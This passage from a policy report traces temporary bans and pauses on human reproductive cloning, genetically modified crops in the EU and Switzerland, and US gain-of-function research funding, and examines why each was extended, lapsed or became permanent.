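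Almost everyone in Congress opposed cloning children, but members disagreed about cloning for research. In 1998 Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ten-year ban on putting cloned embryos into a uterus, while a rival bill would also have outlawed research cloning, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. In 2001 the House of Representatives chose between a permanent ban on both kinds of cloning and a ten-year ban on reproductive cloning alone, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*. The House passed the broader bill that year and again in 2003, but the Senate did not.

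Each side preferred no law to the other side's bill. Opponents of embryo research disliked the narrow ban because it left research cloning legal but forbade transferring the embryos to a uterus, which ensured that scientists would destroy them. Supporters of the research disliked the broad ban because it would have made the work a crime. Neither side had enough votes to pass its bill, so Congress passed nothing.

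### California's moratorium becomes a ban

In 1997, California passed a law that prohibited cloning a person by nuclear transfer and was due to expire on 1 January 2003 (The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning*). In the meantime, an advisory panel studied the subject and recommended a permanent ban on reproductive cloning and regulation of research cloning, rather than another extension. One member doubted that the state had any leverage over privately funded laboratories.

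The state senate voted 22–5 for a permanent ban, almost entirely on party lines. The Republicans who opposed the bill were also against reproductive cloning, but they objected that the bill left research cloning legal, and one said "it's not a cloning ban at all" (California Healthline's *Senate Approves Bills to ‘Make Permanent’ Ban on Reproductive Cloning*). The governor signed it in September 2002, about three months before the moratorium would have expired. The new law also closed a gap by covering the transfer of a human nucleus into an animal's egg.

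This case fits Barnett's description of a moratorium that became an indefinite ban. But inertia cannot explain the ban, because cloning would have become legal under state law if the legislature had done nothing. Supporters of the ban had to win a vote, and they won it after the review that the moratorium had allowed time for.

Sonfield (2002) listed two other states, Louisiana and Rhode Island, whose cloning laws were due to expire in 2003. The Knesset Research and Information Center's *מעמדן של הוראות חוק האוסרות שיבוט* (2009), a comparison of cloning laws for Israel's parliament, listed 13 US states with bans, including Rhode Island but not Louisiana, so Louisiana's law had apparently lapsed.

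### Israel's repeated renewals

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, unanimously passed a five-year ban in December 1998. *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention (Human Cloning and Genetic Manipulation of Reproductive Cells)* (1999) sets a penalty of up to four years in prison for reproductive cloning and also forbids creating a person from sperm or eggs with permanently altered genes. Research cloning remains legal. An advisory committee must report every year on scientific and ethical developments.

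The Knesset renewed the law in 2004, 2009, 2016, 2020 and 2024, each time for four to seven years. In 2009 the government asked for five years and the Knesset granted almost seven, until May 2016. Some members wanted a permanent ban, but scientists persuaded the science committee that this would drive researchers out of the field, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anti cloning law renewed for 7 years*.

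The most recent renewal began with the Israeli government's *הצעת חוק איסור התערבות גנטית (שיבוט אדם ושינוי גנטי בתאי רבייה)* (2024), a bill to extend the law to 31 May 2029. The government argued that the law should stay temporary because a new method suitable for treatment or research might emerge within four or five years. It also valued the deadline because legislators would have to reconsider the ban and make an active decision.

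These reviews have changed the law only by widening it. In 2016 the Knesset voted 31–2 to cover every method of cloning instead of only specified ones (The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset passes law against human cloning for next 4 years*). The 2024 amendment extended the rule on altered genes to cells other than sperm and eggs, in case scientists learn to create a person without either. At a hearing that July, the science committee's legal adviser said she understood the change to forbid experiments like one at the Weizmann Institute, where scientists had grown a model of an early human embryo from reprogrammed cells. Regular review can therefore extend a ban to new research instead of loosening it.

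The first two renewals came late. Committee chairman Meir Sheetrit complained that anyone who had tried to clone a person during the second delay would have gone unpunished. The advisory committee now begins its review a year before the law expires. An official told the 2024 hearing that the early start was meant to prevent another lapse, although she did not think people would start cloning if one occurred (Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 38 מישיבת ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2024)).

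### Russia's lapse and open-ended extension

Russia adopted a five-year ban in 2002 and let it expire on 23 June 2007. More than two years later, the health minister announced another five-year ban, according to RIA Novosti's *We were protected from cloning!* (2009). A deputy minister warned that without a ban Russia might attract foreign scientists who wanted to clone people (The Moscow Times' *Human cloning ban extended*).

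The law that President Dmitry Medvedev signed in March 2010 prohibits human cloning until the state passes a law regulating the use of the technology on people, as JURIST's *Russia president signs bill extending human cloning ban* (2010) reported. It has no five-year limit. Legislators can meet this condition at any time but have little reason to, since few voters want cloning regulated and allowed. Of the three five-year laws, Russia's is the clearest case of a temporary measure that became indefinite while still being called temporary. However, it is poor evidence that pauses continue by themselves, because the five-year ban had ended 33 months before Medvedev signed the new law.

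### Outright bans and the UN declaration

The Knesset's researchers found in 2009 that more than 50 countries prohibited reproductive cloning, mostly by statute, and that only Israel still did so through a temporary law. A few others had previously had temporary laws, but most seem to have banned it outright. The Swiss Federal Constitution (2000), for example, prohibits all forms of cloning. The Netherlands banned reproductive cloning permanently but put a five-year limit on a separate ban on creating embryos for research, which it extended in 2007. Barnett's reference to "various moratoriums worldwide on human cloning" therefore overstates how many of these laws began as pauses.

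The dispute over research cloning also prevented a treaty. In 2001, France and Germany asked the United Nations to begin work on a convention against reproductive cloning, but other governments, including the United States, wanted to prohibit research cloning as well. The talks failed, and on 8 March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning*, 2005).

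The declaration calls on states to outlaw every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting human life. Governments can read this as condemning either all human cloning or only the forms that violate dignity. Opponents said the divided vote deprived the text of political weight, according to Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005). A declaration against reproductive cloning alone would probably have passed with almost no opposition.

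| Jurisdiction | Present law on reproductive cloning | End date or exit condition |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No statute against it, but no federal funding | None |
| California | Banned | None |
| Israel | Banned by a temporary law | 31 May 2029, according to the government's 2024 bill |
| Russia | Banned by a temporary law | A law regulating human cloning |
| Switzerland | Banned by the constitution | None |
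| United Nations | Non-binding declaration against it | None |

No federal statute bans human reproductive cloning in the United States, but since 1998 the Food and Drug Administration has maintained that anyone who wants to clone a person needs its permission, and that it would refuse on safety grounds.

### Why the restraint has lasted

Medical danger is the simplest explanation, and the cloning of monkeys mostly supports it. In January 2018 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai announced the first primates cloned by the method that produced Dolly. The team first transferred embryos made with cells from a macaque fetus to 21 surrogates, which led to six pregnancies and two healthy babies. Embryos made with cells from adult macaques were transferred to 42 surrogates, which led to 22 pregnancies and two babies, both of which soon died. In total, 24 of the 28 pregnancies ended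 without a live birth. Copying an adult person would require adult cells, and none of the monkeys cloned from adult cells survived.

The experiment also showed that primates could be cloned, which many scientists had doubted after years of failed attempts. In 2024 a Shanghai team reported that a cloned rhesus monkey had lived for more than two years. The team had given the cloned embryo placenta-forming cells from an embryo that was not cloned. If such methods keep improving, the safety argument against human cloning will weaken, and the laws against it will depend more on moral objections.

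Those objections would remain even if cloning became safe, because they are part of what Herzog and Parson describe as a conflict of principle. The New Atlantis' *Recommendations* argues that cloning children would confuse family relationships and turn procreation into manufacturing. Still, moral objections to a reproductive technology do not always last. Many people condemned in vitro fertilisation (IVF) before the first IVF birth in 1978, but it later became routine.

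In vitro fertilisation had far more potential users than cloning, however. Most infertile couples can have a child with their own or donated eggs and sperm, so cloning would mainly attract people who had no other way to have a genetic child or who hoped to copy a particular person. Some such people probably exist. Companies already clone dogs, cats and horses, and ViaGen, in Texas, has charged about $50,000 for a dog. Its customers accept a wasteful procedure because they value the copy and because animals bear the physical harm. A bereaved parent might want a copy of a child just as strongly, but a woman would have to carry the pregnancy, and the cloned child would face the risks.

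The few people who want reproductive cloning have also had almost no organised support. Research cloning uses the same technique and offended many of the same religious groups, but patients' organisations, universities and biotechnology companies wanted it, and California protected it in the same year that it permanently banned reproductive cloning. The best-known advocate of reproductive cloning was Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian religious sect. It announced the birth of a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced any proof.

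The danger of the procedure best explains why nobody has cloned a child. Legislators find the bans easy to keep, and the best explanation for that is the lack of organised demand for cloning. The laws themselves may have done little so far. Russia had no ban for 33 months and Israel's lapsed at least twice, yet no cloned child is known to have resulted. This is weak evidence, because the gaps came before anyone had cloned a monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer.

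Better evidence that the law matters would be clinics applying for permission and being refused, customers travelling to countries without a ban, or attempts beginning soon after a ban lapsed. One possible sign of such travel is a 2009 claim by the fertility doctor Panayiotis Zavos that he had transferred cloned embryos to four women, without a successful pregnancy, at a secret location outside the United States. The most convincing test would come if cloning became about as safe as in vitro fertilisation. If clinics then offered it only where it was legal, the bans would be preventing it elsewhere. If hardly anyone asked for it even where it was legal, weak demand would be the better explanation.

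## Genetically modified crops in Switzerland and the European Union

Farmers in North and South America were already growing genetically modified (GM) crops when European governments stopped approving new ones, whereas few people wanted to clone a child. Many of these crops carry a gene from another species that helps them resist insects or survive a weedkiller. They grow in the open and end up in food, unlike the organisms in the gene-splicing experiments that scientists debated at Asilomar.

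The European Union (EU) stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops in 1998 and resumed in 2004. Switzerland began a five-year moratorium on GM farming in 2005 and has extended it until the end of 2030. The two differ much less in what farmers grow than in policy, because farmers in most EU countries do not grow GM crops either.

### How EU approvals stopped

A company that wanted to sell a GM plant in the EU applied to one member state. If another state objected, all the member governments voted on the application by weighted majority. Opponents could therefore block GM crops without passing a law against them, by denying supporters a large enough majority.

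In April 1998 the EU approved its last GM crops before the halt, according to BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999). In June 1999 EU environment ministers talked for more than 20 hours and rejected a French and Greek call for a formal moratorium. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg then declared their own, saying they would have new authorisations suspended until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Europaudvalget's *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering*, a Danish parliamentary paper, contains the text of their declaration.

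In the same paper, Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden said they intended to authorise only GMOs shown not to harm health or the environment. Only three of the fifteen member states signed neither declaration. Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999) reported that the German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, called the result "a de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that".

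The two groups had set very different conditions for ending the moratorium. The EU could meet the first group's condition by legislating, but no experiment could meet the second's, because none can prove that a crop will never do harm. At a later meeting in Paris, the five governments in the first group also demanded rules on liability for environmental damage, according to BioWorld.

The EU adopted the labelling and tracing rules in 2003, and they applied from April 2004. Companies must label food and animal feed made from GM crops even if no trace of the modification remains, and must keep records from the farm to the shop. A conventional product needs no label if it accidentally contains no more than 0.9 per cent approved GM material. The EU also adopted a directive on environmental liability in April 2004.

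### The approval of 2004 and the trade dispute

The first product through was a tinned and fresh sweet maize called Bt11, which makes its own insecticide. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 May 2004* (2004) records its progress:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 1999 | Novartis applies in the Netherlands |
| May 2000 | Dutch assessors find the maize as safe as ordinary sweet maize |
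| June to August 2000 | Other states receive the Dutch report and object |
| April 2002 | The EU's scientific committee agrees with the Dutch |
| February 2004 | The Commission, the EU's executive, asks the member states' ministers to approve it |
| May 2004 | The ministers miss their three-month deadline, and the Commission approves it |

The governments had obtained the rules they asked for, but they still could not agree to approve the maize. David Byrne, the commissioner responsible, reminded them that they had voted for the labelling and tracing rules, according to Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn*. The halt ended because the law let the Commission decide when ministers failed to act. The Commission had also delayed, waiting almost two years after the scientists finished before sending the ministers a proposal.

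In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules allow food safety measures only if they have a scientific basis and do not cause undue delay. US maize exports to the EU had averaged about $300 million a year before the halt and fell to less than a tenth of that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010). American farmers did not separate approved varieties from unapproved ones, so they could sell almost no maize to Europe.

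In September 2006 the WTO panel found that the EU had maintained a moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel, although the EU denied that one had existed. The panel also found undue delay for 24 of 27 products, and ruled that national bans on crops the EU had already approved lacked proper risk assessments (USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*). It rejected several other claims and did not require the EU to change its approval system. Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, think the panel could have been more sensitive to scientific disagreement, because some of the national bans rested on a serious re-examination of the evidence.

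The ruling came more than two years after the Bt11 approval, so it did not end the halt. The complaint may have hastened its end, but the Commission had opposed a general suspension since 1999 and had proposed the labelling and tracing rules in 2001.

### Planting in the EU since 2004

The Bt11 approval allowed companies to import the sweet maize but not to grow it in the EU, according to VOA's *EU OKs Imports of Some Genetically-Modified Corn* (2004). The approval therefore changed little for farmers. In June 2005 environment ministers refused to lift national bans on approved GM products, according to *Environment Council* (2005), from the Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the European Union.

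The Congressional Research Service found that by April 2010 the EU had approved only two GM crops for cultivation in 12 years. One was MON810, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, before the halt, which EU farmers still grow. The other was Amflora, a potato for industrial starch, which its maker withdrew from Europe in 2012.

EU farmers planted about 95,000 hectares of MON810 in 2009, or 0.07 per cent of the world's 134 million hectares of GM crops. The EU area peaked at about 148,000 hectares in 2013, with more than 90 per cent of it in Spain. Spanish farmers were allowed to plant MON810 and had a reason to, because the corn borer, which MON810 kills, does serious damage in parts of the country. Portugal, Romania and the Czech Republic also allowed MON810, but farmers there planted far less, so bans alone cannot explain the small EU area.

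In 2015 the EU made it easier for national governments to ban the cultivation of approved GM crops. Until then, a government had to cite new evidence of risk, and the WTO panel had found that evidence inadequate for every ban it examined. Under the new directive, a government can ask the company to exclude the country from a crop's approval. If the company refuses, the government can ban cultivation for other reasons, such as farm policy, land use or economic effects. By October 2015, seventeen countries and four regions in two others had opted out. The opt-out covers only cultivation, so imported GM food and feed remain legal throughout the EU.

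In most of the EU, open-ended national bans have thus replaced a temporary EU halt. Some of these bans are older than the directive, and they have survived later reforms. An Austrian member of the European Parliament stressed in June 2026 that older kinds of genetic engineering would stay banned nationally (APA-OTS's *Bernhuber pocht auf praxistaugliche Umsetzung bei neuen Züchtungsmethoden* (2026)).

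### Switzerland's five extensions

On 27 November 2005, 55.7 per cent of Swiss voters approved a popular initiative for a five-year moratorium on genetic engineering in agriculture. It banned the commercial planting of GM crops and the use of GM animals in farming. Laboratory research and field trials remained legal, partly so that scientists could study the risks before the moratorium expired. Imports of approved GM food and feed also remained legal.

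The dates and reasons below come mainly from the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021). Those for the last two extensions come mainly from *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024), a report by a parliamentary committee, the Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates.

| Decision | New end date | Main reasons given |
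|---|---|---|
| Popular vote, November 2005 | November 2010 | Public opposition, a GM-free image for Swiss farming, time for research |
| Parliament, March 2010 | November 2013 | Time to develop the scientific basis for a decision |
| Parliament, March 2013 | Late 2017 | Public opposition, GM-free farming as a mark of quality |
| Parliament, June 2017 | December 2021 | The same |
| Parliament, March 2022 | December 2025 | Too little data on gene editing, no agreement on rules |
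| Parliament, June 2025 | December 2030 | Time to pass a law on gene-edited plants |

The lower house approved the latest extension by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025), and nobody in the upper house voted against it, Swissinfo reported. The committee had asked for only two more years, but the government argued for five. GMWatch's *Switzerland extends its GMO moratorium, explicitly covering gene-edited GM plants* (2021) puts the lower-house vote for the previous extension at 144 to 27, although another report gives those figures for a vote on exempting gene-edited plants.

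Like Israel's cloning ban, the moratorium would have lapsed each time unless parliament extended it, but two decisions by parliament made extension easier. Voters had put the original moratorium in the constitution, and extending it there would have required another popular vote, like the one that supporters of the Swiss nuclear moratorium lost in 2003. In 2010 parliament moved it into ordinary law, which opponents could challenge only by collecting signatures for a referendum. In 2017 parliament rejected a government plan for special zones where farmers could grow GM crops, and dropped its own instruction to the government to write rules for keeping GM and conventional crops apart. Swiss law requires that separation, so this removed much of the preparation that supporters of GM crops needed for an orderly end to the moratorium.

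Extending the moratorium has also caused the Swiss few problems. The parliamentary committee found no discernible effect on the economy. In a consultation before the 2022 extension, 80 per cent of 116 respondents supported it, including all 25 cantons that replied and most farming, retail and consumer groups. The United States and Canada objected that the moratorium was protectionist and broke WTO rules.

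### The research programme and its reception

In 2005 the Swiss government commissioned a national research programme (NRP 59) on the benefits and risks of GM plants. It ran 30 projects between 2007 and 2011 at a cost of about 12 million Swiss francs. Eleven examined the environmental risks of GM wheat, maize and strawberries, and none found harm to beneficial organisms, according to TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk say scientists*. The programme also reviewed many foreign studies. It concluded that GM plants posed little danger to health or the environment but offered Swiss farmers almost no benefit at the time, though plants with more suitable properties might benefit them.

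When the results came out in August 2012, a Swiss campaign group called the final report biased and complained that the programme had left out long-term risks (GMWatch's *Swiss GMO study based on industry data* (2012)). The complaint about long-term risks is partly fair, because four years of projects could reveal little about effects that take decades to appear.

In 2009 the government asked for more time to gather evidence. Once the evidence arrived, parliament extended the moratorium for two reasons that did not depend on the crops being risky: the public disliked GM food, and a GM-free label helped Swiss farmers to sell their produce. Farmers also had little reason to campaign for the crops, because the research had found little benefit in growing them. When the government consulted research organisations in 2020 and 2021 on the extension to 2025, several took no explicit position and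 pointed out that the decision did not rest on scientific criteria.

The moratorium was partly meant to allow time for research, but it had become mainly a way to protect a preference against GM crops. Its sponsors had wanted a GM-free image from the start, however, so completing the research programme was probably never going to be enough to end the moratorium.

### Legal permission and actual planting

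The formal end of the EU moratorium after six years made almost no difference to cultivation. French farmers cannot grow MON810, which leaves them in much the same position as farmers in Switzerland, where the moratorium is still in force after 21 years. Spanish farmers can grow it, but under an approval that the EU moratorium never affected.

The end of the EU moratorium affected trade more than planting, because companies could again obtain approval for new GM food and feed. Approval does not guarantee use, however. Switzerland has always allowed imports of approved GM feed, but its feed companies have bought almost none since about 2008. If the Swiss moratorium had lapsed in 2013, low demand would probably have kept commercial planting rare as well, at least until someone developed a GM crop that Swiss farmers and shoppers wanted.

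### Gene editing reopens both systems

Gene editing lets breeders change a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. The resulting plant can be indistinguishable from one produced by natural mutation or conventional breeding. Swiss and EU law nevertheless classed gene-edited plants as GM organisms, so rules written for an older technology applied to them. Gene editing also revived the argument about evidence in Switzerland, where the government said in 2021 that it had too little data to judge the plants' risks.

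From 2028, the EU will treat many gene-edited plants differently from other genetically modified crops. Member states adopted the new regulation on 21 April 2026, and the European Parliament approved it without changes on 17 June (*Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). The regulation treats category 1 plants, whose changes could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding, much like ordinary crops (Lithuanian Ministry of Environment, *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques*, 2026). Other gene-edited plants fall into category 2, which member states may still ban farmers from growing (ISAAA, *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*). Inf'OGM (2026), which opposes the rules, expects them to free the vast majority of gene-edited plants from GM law.

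The Swiss parliament ordered a bill on gene-edited plants by mid-2024, but the government missed that deadline and opened a consultation on a draft in April 2025. The draft covers plants that contain no genes from other species and offer added value to farming, the environment or consumers. Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei's *Neues Gentechnik-Spezialgesetz hebelt Vorsorgeprinzip aus und führt Konsument:innen in die Irre* (2025) rejects the draft, arguing that it would weaken risk assessment and consumer choice. *Neue Züchtungsverfahren* (2026), by the business federation economiesuisse, criticises the draft as too restrictive. In July 2026 the moratorium still covered gene-edited plants.

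The EU's decision will make that position harder to maintain. Switzerland depends heavily on plant varieties from abroad, especially from the EU, and existing tests usually cannot show whether a breeder used gene editing to make a small change. From 2028, Swiss authorities that want to keep gene-edited plants out of fields will have to rely largely on breeders' records.

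## The pauses on gain-of-function research since 2012

Research that could make dangerous viruses more dangerous has stopped three times since 2012. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause that lasted a year. A US funding pause with no stated end date lasted 38 months before the health department replaced it with a review process. Barnett lists this funding pause among the moratoria that ended quickly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension, and in July 2026 his administration turned part of it into a funding ban with no end date.

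### The research and the dispute over it

In biology, "gain of function" means any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most such changes are harmless. The policy dispute is about the small part of this work that might make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species, especially experiments that might produce a pathogen able to start a pandemic.

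The two meanings of "gain-of-function research" have caused trouble for years. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the US government had funded such research in Wuhan, the Chinese city where COVID-19 first appeared. Anthony Fauci, who headed the US infectious disease institute, denied it. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, attributes the dispute to their different definitions. Paul meant any research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant only research that required a special federal review.

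Supporters argue that the research shows which changes would let an animal virus spread among people, so that health agencies can recognise a threat early and prepare vaccines. Opponents reply that a laboratory accident could start the pandemic the research is supposed to prevent, and that published results could help someone make a weapon.

Studying a pathogen first may save lives if it could plausibly appear without the research. But making one that could not plausibly appear otherwise creates a danger and provides little useful protection. Epstein calls the rule against making such pathogens the "No Blue Sky" principle, because it excludes purely imagined threats.

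### The 60-day pause of 2012

In late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. On 20 December the US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish only the main conclusions, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). It acted on the advice of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts.

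On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a voluntary 60-day pause. It covered research that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, as well as experiments with the strains that already spread between ferrets. Other flu research continued. The researchers said they wanted to give governments and organisations time to discuss the work. Unlike the biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974, they had not arranged a meeting to decide what came next. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reported that the World Health Organization (WHO) was still organising a forum.

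That forum, held on 16 and 17 February, is the main reason the pause lasted longer than 60 days. It recommended continuing the pause until the relevant authorities had fully clarified the safety and security conditions for the research, and the researchers agreed. This replaced the fixed end date with a condition that governments in several countries had to meet, each at its own pace. The decision on publication came much sooner. In March the advisory board reversed its advice, unanimously for one revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other, and both papers appeared that year.

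By October, team leaders Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka were arguing in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to wait until every country had decided what precautions to require. Dutch advisers had found Fouchier's existing precautions adequate, Canada required the highest level of containment, and the United States was still working on its rules. Fouchier thought the remaining decisions might take up to three more years and asked, "So, how long do you want us to wait?" (Greenfieldboyce, in *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research*).

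The pause ended on 23 January 2013, after 369 days, about six times its stated term. *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre et al., 2013), a letter with 40 signatories, declared that researchers could resume where their governments and institutions had approved the work. It said they should not restart in countries that had yet to set conditions, including the United States, the largest funder of flu research, or on US-funded projects abroad. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its conditions four weeks later, on 21 February. It would fund such H5N1 experiments only if the virus could evolve naturally, no safer method could answer the question and officials above the funding agency had approved the project.

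Researchers who wanted to do the experiments had thus both declared and ended the pause. In their letter, they asserted that the benefits outweighed the risks because a transmissible virus might emerge in nature anyway, but they did not estimate either. Still, they left the decision to restart with each government, and the American conditions were stricter than any in force when the two teams began.

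### The US funding pause of 2014 to 2017

A series of accidents in US government laboratories reopened the dispute in 2014. Staff shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. The accidents showed that even leading laboratories made serious errors, though none involved gain-of-function research. Scientists in the Cambridge Working Group urged a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, a rival group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was safe and essential, and that its results were too unpredictable for accurate risk-benefit analysis.

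On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped federal funding for projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals through the air. SARS and MERS are coronavirus diseases that had each killed hundreds of people. The pause applied to every federal agency but left privately funded work legal. It was to last until the government had finished "a robust and broad deliberative process" and adopted a new policy.

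The head of an agency could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Almost half the projects therefore resumed before the pause ended.

| Stage | Completed | Months since the pause began |
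|---|---|---|
| Risk-benefit assessment by a contractor, Gryphon Scientific | April 2016 | 18 |
| Advisory board's recommendations | May 2016 | 19 |
| White House guidance to departments | January 2017 | 27 |
| HHS review framework | December 2017 | 38 |

Gryphon Scientific mostly compared the risks of modified viruses with those of natural ones. Too little was known about human error in laboratories to estimate the absolute chance of a pandemic, so Scientists for Science had been partly right about the limits of such an analysis. But the relative risks were enough for the advisory board to conclude that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

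Under the board's definition, a project would fall into that subset and need special review if researchers could reasonably anticipate that it would produce a pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, whatever the starting organism. Some scientists objected that nobody can know a pathogen's properties before making it. Epstein answers that any rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on prediction, since it makes no sense to do the experiment to find out whether it should be done.

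The White House guidance of 9 January 2017 largely adopted the board's definition and its principles for approving research, including a version of the No Blue Sky rule. It was looser on disease surveillance and vaccine production, exempting them outright where the board had said they would generally not need special review.

The guidance kept the pause in force for each department until that department set up its own review process. HHS did so that December. No other department ever did, so the pause formally remained in force for the rest of the government. This probably made little difference, because HHS had funded the experiments that started the dispute.

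### Why the review took over three years

The government set no deadline and took most of the steps in sequence. The advisory board waited for Gryphon's assessment, the White House waited for the board, and HHS waited for the White House. Collecting evidence and advice took the first 19 months, and turning the advice into rules took another 19. The White House issued its guidance 11 days before a new president took office, and the change of administration probably slowed the final stage.

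Few people had a strong reason to push for a quick end to the funding pause. It affected a small number of laboratories, and exemptions had already freed the most urgent projects. Without the exemptions, there would have been more pressure to end it, but the delay would also have done more harm. By contrast, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing reactors, utilities had finished plants standing idle, and none of the commission's pauses lasted much longer than two years.

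### Review in place of a stop

Review under the 2017 framework had clear advantages over the pause. The pause applied to only three kinds of virus. It halted some useful work on them but would not have covered an equally dangerous experiment on a fourth. The framework covered any pathogen, and reviewers could request changes to an experiment as well as approve or reject it.

HHS reviewed only four projects under the framework in seven years. It approved two that the 2014 pause had frozen, after changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. It funded a third without its most dangerous part and refused the fourth in 2024. These outcomes suggest that the reviewers took their task seriously.

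The small number of projects reviewed is harder to defend. Epstein reports that it surprised people who had helped write the policy. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, the framework's term for what it covered. Some respondents may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the term. Unless that explains the gap, most of this research was not being reviewed.

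Of the 11 projects that NIH stopped under the 2014 pause and did not exempt, only two went through review under the 2017 framework, partly because the framework's definition was narrower. The pause applied if a project might make a virus either more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, while the framework required a pathogen that was likely to be both highly virulent and highly transmissible in people. The other nine projects may have fallen outside the new definition, dropped the disputed experiments or ended.

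Referral was another weak point, because the department's reviewers saw only the projects the funding agency sent them. NIH decided its grant for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside both the pause and the framework, although it required the researchers to stop and report if a modified virus grew much better than the original. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes an informal committee that relied on assumptions when it vetted the project in 2016. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against such research, and Epstein thinks the policy's subjective wording entitled NIH to decide the grant wasn't covered. NIH also says the viruses in the project were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have been its source. But the emails support the complaint that officials made important decisions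 casually and out of public view.

HHS did little to answer that complaint. It kept its reviewers' names secret and did not announce its first two approvals, which became public when *Science* reported them in 2019. The pause ended with a new policy, as promised, but most of the research the pause had covered could resume without special review.

### The 2024 policy and the suspension of 2025

The COVID-19 pandemic increased support for stricter rules, although nobody has established whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a policy that combined oversight of potential pandemic pathogens and other research open to misuse, but still covered only government-funded work. Epstein's main criticism is that the policy dropped the No Blue Sky principle, so officials could approve creating a pathogen that would otherwise have almost no chance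 of causing a pandemic.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the replacement was complete. Two days later, NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for such research (NIH's *Implementation Update*). In June, it gave grant holders 13 days to report any work that met the new definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

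That definition was far wider than the one from 2017. As quoted in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), it covered any research that could cause disease by making a germ or toxin more harmful or easier to transmit, and it did not mention pandemics. The suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

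This suspension is better counted as a new pause than as a continuation of the old one, because HHS had been free to fund the research for more than seven years in between. The argument over COVID-19 also explains the return of restrictions better than the earlier pause does.

### The rules since July 2026

The 120 days ran out on 2 September 2025, and the White House approved the replacement policy more than ten months later, on 20 July 2026. The policy (United States Government, 2026) sets four funding rules.

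| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Research that might qualify as dangerous | Allowed if an independent body finds that it does not |
| Research in countries of concern, or abroad by people or institutions of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research abroad | Allowed if local oversight is adequate |

Under the policy, research counts as dangerous if it has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The funding ban on this research, which replaced a temporary suspension, has no end date, though the White House must review the policy at least every four years.

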